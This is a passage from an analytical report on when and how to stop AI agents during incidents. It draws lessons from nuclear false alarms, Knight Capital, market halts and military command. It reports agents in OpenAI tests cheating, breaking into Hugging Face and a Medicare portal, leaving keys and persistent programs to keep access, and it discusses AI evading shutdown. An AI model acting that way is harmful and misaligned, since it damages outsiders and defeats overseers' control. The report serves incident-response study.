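The next year, a faulty computer chip at NORAD began replacing zeros with 2s in messages about the number of missiles. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and soon 200. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, gives the times. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to start their engines, and it ended the alert after 33 minutes. The fault returned on 6 June, despite a modification meant to catch it, and the crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes.

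Officers had good reason for doubt on both days. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, and the command posts were seeing different numbers that followed no sensible pattern. The officers had an independent second check, which the hypothetical detector lacked.

SAC started its bombers' engines before anyone had finished checking the warning, and Hart and Goldwater thought this was right. The bombers would have had only minutes to escape an attack, and crews could shut the engines down again. Sending the planes to attack would have required many more decisions by senior leaders. SAC later told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the sensors' own data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. This should prevent some false alerts but cause a short delay.

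Even reversible precautions had drawbacks. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter of a "tremendous danger". Soviet officers could have mistaken American planes taking off for preparations to attack, which might have led to escalation. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead someone to ignore a real one. A precaution can also continue after it is no longer needed. On 3 June, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat.

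President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, nearly passed on a false alarm. His military assistant woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which better fits an alert that began at 2:26 a.m. If Kimball is right, Brzezinski believed the warning while duty officers lower down already suspected it was false, and the warning had reached him before the reasons to doubt it.

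The officers' restraint doesn't prove that people would always judge an alert correctly. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the Archive summarises, thinks officials might have reacted more dangerously if a false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. A real attack is more likely in a crisis, so the same display is more credible, but a malfunction is just as possible as before. False warnings also continued after the repairs, according to testimony in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* by GAO, the congressional auditor.

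### Petrov and the Patriot batteries

Stanislav Petrov is the best-known person to have held back. He was the officer on duty in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles, and he correctly judged the report to be false. Soviet leaders would have had little time to correct a mistake. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* puts their warning time at 15 to 30 minutes.

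The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) probably claims too much when it credits Petrov, an officer who doubted an attack warning, with single-handedly preventing a retaliatory launch. His job was to report warnings, and his superiors would have had to order a launch. But a confident report would have pushed them towards one, and he had only minutes to decide what to tell them.

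Help Net Security's *Who will be the Stanislav Petrov in your organization?*, an opinion piece from August 2026, uses Petrov's story to argue for keeping human judgement in AI incidents. The story is a strong argument against letting a machine launch missiles but a weak one against letting a machine pause an agent. A false launch would start a nuclear war, while waiting would at worst reduce a country's ability to retaliate. If a false launch is 20 times as bad as waiting, launching is justified only when the attack is at least 95 per cent likely to be real. For the pause in the invented example, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. Someone who took Petrov as a model for AI incidents might let a dangerous agent keep running because the alert was probably false.

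American soldiers operating Patriot air-defence batteries made the mistake that Petrov avoided. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, one battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at the battery, and that the Tornado's identification signal wasn't working. The soldiers had about a minute to decide and followed their rules for self-defence. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited.

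The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions past some 60 Patriot units, giving the batteries millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very low error rate could kill someone. But the batteries also intercepted Iraqi ballistic missiles, so requiring soldiers to wait every time could have led to deaths too.

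### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than 460 million dollars because it stopped a system too late. The SEC, which regulates American stock markets, described the failure in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July 2012, a technician installed new trading software on seven servers but missed the eighth, which still had defective code from years before. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders without checking whether it had already filled the customers' orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

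Knight had a chance to catch the fault earlier. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned an error in the old code, but nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them when they arrived.

Senior staff saw an unusually large position building as soon as trading began, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from and had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which set off the defective code on those servers too.

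Knight lost an average of about 10 million dollars a minute, although the loss didn't build up evenly. Suppose that disconnecting the system for a check would have cost 1 million dollars. At the average rate, letting a serious fault run for another ten minutes would have cost 100 million, so disconnecting was worthwhile if the chance of such a fault was more than 1 per cent. Anyone watching billions of dollars of unexplained shares pile up had reason to put the chance far higher. Disconnecting before attempting a repair would also have made the failed repair harmless.

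An automatic check could have stopped the system without diagnosing the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm ended up with positions worth more than $6 billion. Investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, as Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports.

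### When markets pause

Stock and futures exchanges halt trading automatically, so they have experience of pauses that worked and pauses that made things worse. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. According to the regulators' *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), quoted in Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

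The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says the pause led to the recovery that day. CME has an interest in saying so, but the regulators' presentation, SEC and CFTC (2010), also dates the rebound from the pause. The recovery didn't depend on the largest seller stopping, since its program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Still, we can't know whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

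The pause also didn't protect everyone. FIA, a futures industry association, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal but far fewer orders were waiting than before. A second shortage of buyers, this time in individual shares, began at about 2:45. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as errors, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. The exchanges and the SEC responded by introducing five-minute halts for any share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

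Halts for individual securities also caused trouble on 24 August 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) records that the E-Mini had fallen by its 5 per cent limit before shares began trading at 9:30 a.m. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a single share. Their prices normally stay close to the value of the basket because traders buy one and sell the other when the two differ. But safeguards had kept nearly half of the shares inside the funds from opening on time on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, so fund prices fell sharply and set off further halts.

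Each halt may have been reasonable on its own, but together they cut off information that the rest of the market needed. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that fund providers, market makers and exchange officials broadly agreed that the rules had to change, but not on how. Similarly, if an automatic stop halts one AI agent and others that depend on it start failing, a monitor may flag them as well.

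China's experience was worse. From 4 January 2016, its exchanges halted trading for 15 minutes if the main share index fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. The index hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January, trading ended for the day within half an hour of the opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt traps them and so make the halt more likely.

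China had set its limits close together in a market where falls of 5 per cent weren't rare, and its second halt lasted for hours. The five-second pause in Chicago was too short to trap anyone. These differences probably explain much of the contrast, but with only two cases we can't separate the effect of a pause's length from the effect of market sentiment.

### When to hand control back

A company that pauses an agent also has to decide when to let it work alone again. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a supervisor who can switch control between a person and an AI. The person directs the work with AI assistance and chooses how carefully to check it. Letting the AI work alone costs less but carries more risk.

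The model doesn't treat incidents as independent. Each one temporarily makes others more likely, as when an agent misreads a test result and then edits the wrong file. In simplified form, the rate of incidents of type $i$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_i(t) = \mu_i + \sum_j \int_0^t \phi_{ij}(t-s)\,dN_j(s)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the background rate and $N_j$ counts past incidents of type $j$. The function $\phi_{ij}$ describes how much an incident of type $j$ still raises the rate of type $i$ after time $t-s$. The two types of incident are false beliefs about the project and mistaken actions. The model assumes that human checking weakens the effect of past incidents and that the supervisor sees every incident as soon as it happens.

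Yan and colleagues trained a program to make the supervisor's decisions in a simulation. The program's score combines the quality of the work with penalties for supervision, switching and risk. All the scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Starting with the AI in control | Starting with a person in control |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, using the timing of past incidents | −93.6 | −94.7 |
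| Switch, without that timing | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Never switch | −98.1 | −96.0 |

Switching control with a good memory of past incidents gave the best results whether the supervisor or the AI started in control. Without that memory, a supervisor who started in control did better by keeping it than by switching. In runs that began with the AI in control, people held control 0.9 per cent of the time when past incidents had half their normal effect, 46 per cent at the normal effect and 74 per cent at one and a half times it. A larger penalty for switching led to fewer switches, so whoever started in control tended to keep it. That is another reason to make pausing and restarting easy.

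These results come from a simulation whose designers chose how well checking works. Evidence from real agents covers only the first part of the argument. In two sets of agents' records, past incidents improved predictions of later ones, though Yan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. The model also excludes late detection and emergency stops, so it can't show whether to stop a fast incident immediately. It can help a supervisor decide how closely to watch an agent over the following hours.

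It does suggest correcting the threshold calculation, which assumed every run was equally likely to be dangerous. If a recent incident made danger ten times as likely, the chance that an alert is true would rise from 1 to 9 per cent, and a full stop would become worthwhile. By this reasoning, OpenAI's alert of 27 June deserved more attention because of the events of May.

### Which mistakes leave a record

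People know about Knight because it lost so much money. A broker that disconnected a healthy system for ten minutes would probably write off the loss and tell nobody. Public records therefore contain many expensive late stops but few cheap false ones, which may make stopping early look better than it is.

The record of missile warnings is biased in a different way. A false alarm that started a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it, so in every recorded case people held back or noticed the error in time. Some harmless alarms also stayed secret. The public did not learn of a six-second alarm on 28 May 1980 until the National Security Archive published Brown's memo.

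The senators' count of conferences is more informative than the famous stories because it includes the uneventful cases. It shows that officers could handle thousands of harmless signals without launching a missile, though aircraft took off after a few false alarms. But no attack came in those 18 months, so the count can't show how often they would have missed one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have recognised a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data.

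AI companies have published detailed accounts of several late stops this year, but few figures on false ones. They could fill much of this gap by recording every stop, the losses it caused and whether the danger was real. A company would learn within weeks how much harm a false stop does, since false stops are common. It would find the harm from a late stop much harder to estimate, because there are few cases and the next one may be very different.

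## Where the comparison with military command holds and where it fails

Much of the evidence on response times comes from armed forces, which have long had to plan for decisions made in minutes. Military lessons apply to AI incidents only where the differences between an enemy and an AI agent don't matter. An enemy hides its forces and fights back, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers and were trying to pass a test.

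### Boyd's loop

The military idea people borrow most often is the OODA loop, a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, developed it over years of briefings to officers and politicians after he retired in 1975. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a posthumous edition of his slides, Boyd (2018) advises fighting at a faster tempo than the enemy or, better still, getting inside the enemy's loop.

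The idea came from dogfights. When a pilot's aircraft can change speed and direction quickly, his opponent keeps reacting to a position he has already left. Boyd thought the same could happen to a whole army, and he wanted to confuse the enemy into overreacting to some events and underreacting to others.

Orientation is the picture of the world that people use to interpret what they see. Boyd considered it the most important part of the loop because it shapes what people notice, decide and do. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, stresses that he saw the real advantage in disrupting the enemy's orientation, not in speed alone. Many readers took away a simpler lesson about speed. The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* credits Boyd with the claim that whoever consistently completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows each time. Kratman's *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*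 quotes the manual in order to criticise it.

Boyd is partly responsible for this reading. As late as 1989 he described the loop as four steps in a fixed order, according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, a post on Slightly East of New, a website about his ideas. He didn't draw a fuller version until the 1990s.

### What the critics say

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, draws heavily on Boyd but also lists the main objections to his loop. Critics say that it is too simple, places too much weight on speed, is too imprecise to test, and adds little outside air combat, for instance in a civil war or a nuclear crisis. Defenders reply that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders think, not as a scientific model.

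Colonel Storr, another critic, interviewed fighter aces and concluded that the loop doesn't describe most air combat. Beakley, in *Guest Post*, defends Boyd but concedes that in many kills the pilot who was shot down never saw his attacker. A pilot who doesn't know he is under attack can't become confused about it. Beakley answers that Boyd used air combat only as a familiar example of how a better tempo creates an opening.

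Boyd's historical research is also disputed. Stephen Robinson's 2021 book *The Blind Strategist* argues that the research was flawed and led Boyd to poor conclusions, according to a review of the same name in Strategic Studies Quarterly. The Marine Corps Association's *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy* calls Robinson's critique "facile and hyperbolic" but accepts that Boyd wasn't a professional historian.

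Boyd's slides partly support the doubters. He lists 12 successful uses of blitzkrieg, the fast armoured attack he admired, and five unsuccessful ones. One of the successes is the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, which met almost no armed resistance, so it isn't evidence that a faster loop beats an enemy. He also relied on German generals' accounts of why their methods worked. Boyd was campaigning to change how the United States fought and bought weapons, and he chose his examples to persuade.

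### Does the response have to win a race?

Responders can be much slower than an agent as long as they complete one response before the harm becomes irreversible. By the Marine Corps manual's reasoning, they would already have lost in the invented example, because an agent that acts every ten seconds completes 540 cycles during the 90-minute chain. But in July, OpenAI had more than three days to complete a response, however many messages its agents exchanged.

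A company that learns to respond faster to AI incidents also keeps that advantage. Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, points out that rival armies can obtain similar technology, so each side's improvement may cancel the other's. An AI agent in a test doesn't speed up in response to a better on-call team, although the next model may be faster.

Boyd's loop does describe one real danger. If events move quickly, the responders' picture can be out of date by the time they act on it. On 19 July, agents replaced parts of OpenAI's test environment before anyone had begun to stop them. Suppose that about once an hour something happens that would make a planned stop miss its target, such as an agent obtaining a new password. If these changes occur at random, the chance that the plan still fits after $t$ minutes is

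$$P = e^{-t/60}$$

That is 61 per cent after half an hour and 22 per cent after 90 minutes. A faster response helps, and so does a broader order. Cancelling one password works only if the responders know which password the agent is using. Halting every run of the test requires much less knowledge, so that order is less likely to be out of date.

Boyd also observed that the cycle takes longer at higher levels of command, because senior officers have more events to consider. He wanted junior commanders to work at their own faster pace within their superiors' slower plan. This advice is useful even without an enemy. An engineer can pause a test within minutes, while executives take several days to decide whether to restart it.

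### What carries over

Time budgets are the easiest part of military command to apply to AI incidents, because the arithmetic is the same whether the deadline is a missile's arrival or anything else. But an AI company can only estimate its deadline, so it should leave a wide margin.

It also makes sense in both settings to settle authority in advance, because the person in charge may be out of reach. Boyd's slides describe the German version of mission command as a contract, so a subordinate may object before agreeing to a task that it is impossible or that he lacks the resources. An engineer whose job is to halt a test within 30 minutes should have the same right. In August, OpenAI was still building a tool to find and stop all runs of one kind, so such an engineer would have had good grounds to object.

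Stated intent carries over less completely to AI companies. Boyd thought that superiors can't safely give subordinates freedom unless both share an outlook. He quotes the German general Günther Blumentritt, who said that his army's officers had received exactly the same training during long years of peace. The researchers and security engineers at an AI company have had no such preparation, so they may interpret a test's stated purpose differently.

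Boyd recommended putting people with different skills through the same variety of situations, so that they would form similar pictures of events and need to explain less to one another. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule depends on three teams reaching a conclusion together at short notice, so they should practise together too. Smith and colleagues report that players in the 2025 RAND exercises also saw preparation as important, with a detailed response plan, ready before the crisis, among their three main priorities. A general's praise for his own army is weak evidence that shared training works, but a company can test this by timing teams that have trained together and teams that haven't.

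### Where the comparison fails

A company can usually stop or slow its own AI test, which an army can't do to its enemy, and it can read what the agents have written. However, the people deciding whether to stop the test may have spent weeks preparing it and so want it to continue, whereas nobody at a military headquarters wants the enemy's advance to continue.

Mission command also assumes trustworthy subordinates. Johnson emphasises that it relies on trust, a shared outlook and unspoken understanding. The assumption fits the engineer on call, whom the company has chosen and trained, but not the agents she is there to check. In July, OpenAI's agents had considerable freedom in how they carried out their task, and many of them looked for ways to cheat. The doctrine therefore supports giving engineers, but not agents, more freedom to act.

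Agents also differ from soldiers in that thousands of them may be copies of one model. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing something dangerous on a given day. If the agents fail independently, the company will average ten incidents a day, with between 4 and 17 on nearly all days. If they all share a flaw that some event triggers in every copy at once, the company may have 99 quiet days and then 1,000 incidents on the hundredth. The average is still ten a day, but a response team that can handle ten incidents a day would be overwhelmed by 1,000.

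A general who catches one soldier looting learns only a little about the others, whereas a company that catches one copy of a model misbehaving learns much more about the rest and may be right to stop them all. But copies don't always act alike. Only a small share of the agents in OpenAI's July tests joined the main message board, perhaps because they had different tasks and came across different things.

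Armies also have legal powers that companies lack. A soldier who refuses a lawful order can go to prison, and a commander can give orders to every unit under him. OpenAI and Hugging Face had no common superior, and neither could give the other orders. On 11 September 2001 the warnings arrived too late even though the air-traffic and air-defence authorities belonged to the same government, and two companies that have never worked together would probably do worse.

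Finally, stopping is usually riskier in battle than in an AI test. A warship that switches off its guns during an attack may sink, so navies have good reason to keep weapons running even when they are unsure. Pausing a test usually loses only computing time. Officers learn that hesitation is dangerous, and for them acting often means moving or attacking. An engineer can follow the same advice with much less risk, because for her acting usually means pausing. Pausing is riskier when the agents are defending a network against a live attack, because it would help the attacker.

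### When the system resists or has spread

The comparison becomes much closer if an AI system works against the people trying to stop it, or runs on machines they don't control.

| | A company's own test | A system that resists or has spread |
|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off | The company | Several owners, who have to cooperate |
| What responders can see | The agents' full records | Traces, some of them misleading |
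| Effect of a delay | More harm of the same kind | More harm, and time for the system to prepare |
| Number of moves | One stop may be enough | Each measure may provoke a countermove |
| When it is over | When the runs have stopped | When no working copy remains |

Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system under containment might leave dormant copies on other devices or persuade people to release it. He would target the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity that such a system needs to operate at scale. This resembles cutting an army's supply lines instead of chasing every unit.

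He is describing future systems, but in July OpenAI's agents left behind keys that later agents used to regain access. This had a similar effect, though the agents had no apparent plan to resist.

Boyd's ideas are more helpful here than in an ordinary test, because the two sides are reacting to each other. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* argues that absolute speed can be misleading, since a side that understands how its opponent sees the situation can deceive that opponent. A defender could, for instance, leave a false password where no legitimate program would need it and raise an alarm if anything tries it. An agent that uses the password gives itself away however fast it is, but the trick will fail if the agent suspects it.

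Gruetzemacher also borrows the idea of deterrence. He thinks that sturdier infrastructure and credible plans to shut systems down would make an AI less certain that it could take control, and so less likely to try. This assumes that the AI would notice these preparations and weigh them roughly as its designers would. Military researchers have questioned whether machines would.

### Flash war and the RAND wargame

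In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at CNAS, warns of a "flash war", which he compares to the 2010 stock market flash crash. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides might react to one another so quickly that fighting spreads before any leader has decided to fight. The Chicago exchange could pause trading during the crash because it ran the market, but no one has that control over both sides in a war. Similarly, if two companies' AI agents clashed, each company could stop only its own agents, and the first to do so might suffer for it.

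RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues) explores this danger through a wargame. The game was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Players chose how independently their systems could act, and they used these settings to signal their resolve. Giving systems more independence can look resolute, but it also leaves people less time to change their minds.

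The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. In RAND's interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Yuna Wong says the game's designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. Instead the fighting grew until people died, and from then on "It was a different game". The study also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. That is a problem for Gruetzemacher's hope of deterrence. But current language models are much better at interpreting what people write than the systems of 2020 were, so researchers should test this conclusion again.

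RAND called the study exploratory, and its findings on escalation come from one game with one scenario. The game used no real autonomous weapons, so people had to decide how the machines would behave. It shows that unintended escalation is plausible but can't show how likely it is.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more careful experiment, in which the think tank ran crisis games in early 2023 as a randomised trial, varying what players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they generally combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures. This doesn't contradict RAND's result, because CSIS studied how people plan against a rival that has AI, not what happens when two sides' machines react to each other within seconds.

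War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* calls for more wargames that work like experiments, with controlled conditions and enough repetitions to test a hypothesis. RAND's scenario would suit this. Half the groups could have systems that fire on their own, while the other half would have to approve each attack. If conflicts escalated more often in the first half, that would be much better evidence for flash war than any single game.

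### What people still have to decide

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) doubt that AI will make wars faster and expect uncertainty and friction within organisations instead. They break a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, according to a summary by Georgia Tech, Lindsay's university. Judgement means working out which action best serves an organisation's goals and values. AI makes prediction cheaper, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. According to the abstract, most of which is reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), armed forces using AI will also tend to become more complex, and their enemies will try to interfere with their data and judgement.

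Setting the threshold for stopping an agent requires both prediction and judgement. The probability that the danger is real is a prediction, and an AI monitor can help with it. The harm a false stop would do and the harm an immediate stop would prevent also depend on what the company values, for instance how it weighs a stranger's private data against a week of its own research. Cheaper monitors will produce more alerts, and each will need this judgement. But people can make many of these judgements beforehand by setting thresholds for the kinds of incident they expect, so human judgement may become more important without anyone having to exercise it during an incident.

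Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument is theoretical and predates AI agents that could carry out long tasks. They treat AI mainly as a tool for prediction, while the agents of 2026 also choose and take actions. Their distinction between prediction and judgment still applies to the decision to stop an agent, because the company's values don't change as its agents become more capable.

Johnson worries more about how speed affects people. He cites research showing that they defer to machines more readily when a task is stressful and time is short. During a fast incident, an engineer might therefore accept a monitor's all-clear signal that she would question under less pressure. Johnson also fears the rise of "tactical generals", senior commanders who see live data from the battlefield and start making junior officers' decisions for them. The junior officers then get less practice and are unprepared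 if the connection to headquarters fails.

He argues from theory and history and does not test these claims. At least one of his examples is unreliable. He writes that Petrov overrode an automated directive to launch nuclear weapons, but Petrov's job was to report warnings. Still, the temptation he describes is easy to imagine at an AI company, where an executive who can see every alert live could start overruling engineers' pauses from home. The company could let executives watch but bar them from cancelling a pause until the responders had finished their first report. The engineers would then get their practice, and the executive would have to read the evidence before restarting anything.

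## Whether an order to stop takes effect, within a company and beyond it

After someone decides to stop an AI system, the order still has to reach every copy of it. OpenAI stopped the first ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the 19 July alert, but it was still finding things to switch off ten days later.

### OpenAI's ten-day shutdown

The responders began with the test, ExploitGym. In the first hours of 20 July they shut down six groups of programs that agents had started on their own, along with the accounts and message repositories described earlier. They also blocked ExploitGym from starting and took it off the list of available tests, because otherwise a researcher or a scheduled job could have launched new runs the same morning.

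OpenAI then restricted the research environment's connections by moving every job into its own small virtual machine, blocking outgoing traffic, and eventually removing the package server.

The models took longest. OpenAI locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and are needed to run it. But staff were also using the model family for other work and had saved several versions of it, known as checkpoints.

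| Date | What OpenAI stopped | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, from 17:37 | The first ExploitGym runs | Other runs, and the means to start new ones |
| 20 July | ExploitGym everywhere, and outgoing network access | The same models in other work |
| By 23 July | All work using the model family, according to reports at the time | At least one more checkpoint |
| 25 July | All training and use of the main model and of models derived from it | The same checkpoint |
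| 29 July | The remaining checkpoint, which had little traffic | Decisions about what to restart |

OpenAI doesn't explain how the steps of 23 and 25 July relate to each other. If all work using the family had stopped by the 23rd, little should have been left to stop two days later. Perhaps the first step ended particular jobs and the second was a general ban. Either way, for six days the company believed the family was off while one version of it was still available.

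Simple arithmetic makes such a mistake likely. Suppose a company has 100 copies of a model in use and its search finds each one with a probability of 99 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

To bring that below 5 per cent, the search would have to find each copy about 99.95 per cent of the time. Real searches don't fail independently, since a copy missing from one list may be missing from all of them, but stopping nearly every copy is still much easier than stopping all of them. Staff are also most likely to overlook copies with little traffic, because nobody complains when they stay on.

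### What stays behind when the agents stop

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. In July the agents had obtained the key that the package server used to sign administrators' passes. Anyone with that key could make a new pass, so deleting the agents' accounts did not by itself end their access. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected machines, database and storage.

Agents had also stored their own software on the package server under the name of a trusted program. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. But test machines could have fetched it when they restarted, so a responder could have spread the problem by restarting machines, which is an ordinary part of recovering from an incident.

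The third example was a program that OpenAI could not have shut down itself. Agents had installed it on Hugging Face's servers, where it checked a public page for new commands every five seconds. It could run without the agent that had written it. If OpenAI had switched off all its agents on the evening of 11 July, the program would have kept checking the page until Hugging Face removed it, though it would probably have done little with nobody to send it commands.

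*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies are building layers of tools to detect suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents, and shut down the resources the agents need to keep going, because no single switch turns off a powerful AI system. OpenAI says it wants shutdowns in severe cases to happen without human help. Its unfinished tool for finding and halting runs across the company would do part of this work, but only for runs it can detect.

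OpenAI was more careful about restarting than it had been on 7 July. It now decides separately for each kind of work whether a model may run again, and under what network limits and monitoring. Even with ExploitGym stopped, milder cyber tests could not resume automatically.

Most organisations that use agents have less control than OpenAI had, because their agents run on another company's model. As the consultant Alex Goryachev points out, such an organisation can shut down only its own connection to the model. It would have to ask the supplier to do anything more, so the contract should specify whom to call and how fast the supplier must act.

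### The Medicare portal

When an agent harms an outsider, the company that runs it may be the only one that knows. An agent researching medical spending for OpenAI broke into a public statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and the Australian government didn't know for almost three months. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

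| From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal, 19 June | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI's record, 12 August | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | At least 29 days |
| Email arrives | Agency staff see it, 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 35½ hours |
| Staff see the email | Agency takes the portal offline, 15 September, 6 p.m. | 4 days 4 hours |
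| Portal goes offline | Prime minister's office learns of the incident, 19 September | About 4 days |

OpenAI found the break-in after the Hugging Face affair, while reviewing billions of past runs, so it could hardly have found every case at once. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the company had by then identified the break-in and knew whose portal it was. It had contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, the same day it found that company's credentials.

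OpenAI emailed an address that the public uses to report security flaws, and staff checked that inbox once a day. They saw the message on a Friday afternoon and began testing the claim on Monday. A telephone call to someone on duty might have avoided most of the weekend's delay.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese thought OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister responsible for technology, said that companies must report incidents promptly, completely and to the right address, and that OpenAI's report had not met this standard.

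The nine days it took for the news to reach Albanese's office mattered much less. Two days before they briefed the minister's advisers, officials at the agency had already agreed to take the portal offline. They didn't need a politician's permission, so the long chain above them delayed only the sharing of information. In some later messages, staff in the minister's office worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company not to publish anything without agreement.

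The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records, and the government called the impact low. By September there was presumably no agent left to stop, but the email made it possible to close the hole. For the 88 days since the agent's visit, the hole had been open to anyone else who found it.

### What reporting deadlines are for

Several governments now set deadlines for companies to report serious AI incidents. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send a first report within two days if their model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. California's SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death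 or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

None of these rules required OpenAI to warn the Australian agency, but they give a standard for judging how long the company took to do so. The table applies the rules as if they had required the warning, counting from 12 August.

| Rule | Time allowed | Deadline in the Medicare case |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 15 August |
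| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August |
| California's SB 53, no imminent danger | 15 days | 27 August |
| What OpenAI did | 29 days | 10 September |

Even the slowest of these deadlines would have brought the warning forward by two weeks. It would not have shortened the preceding 54 days, because each deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident or establishes that it happened. A company that looks less carefully therefore gets more time before it must report, and regulators can counter that incentive only by also requiring companies to monitor their agents.

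The deadlines are far too long to help stop an incident like the one at Hugging Face. A 72-hour deadline starting at 04:38 on 11 July, when the first data came back from a Hugging Face server, would have expired on the morning of 14 July. By then the agents had copied private data and source code, and Hugging Face had locked them out. But OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible until 20 July, so its 72 hours would have started after the attack was over.

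Reports to a regulator serve less urgent purposes. They let officials notice that several companies have had the same problem, check whether a repair worked, and warn others who use the same software. A victim needs an immediate warning with enough technical detail to act on. A law could require the company both to telephone the victim within an hour of recognising the break-in and to send the regulator a full account days later.

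The categories also leave gaps. California's law mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal and hurts nobody probably falls outside it. Lawmakers have begun to address this with a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the US bills mentioned earlier, which would add broader incident reporting and penalties connected with near misses, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

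### Who could order a company to stop

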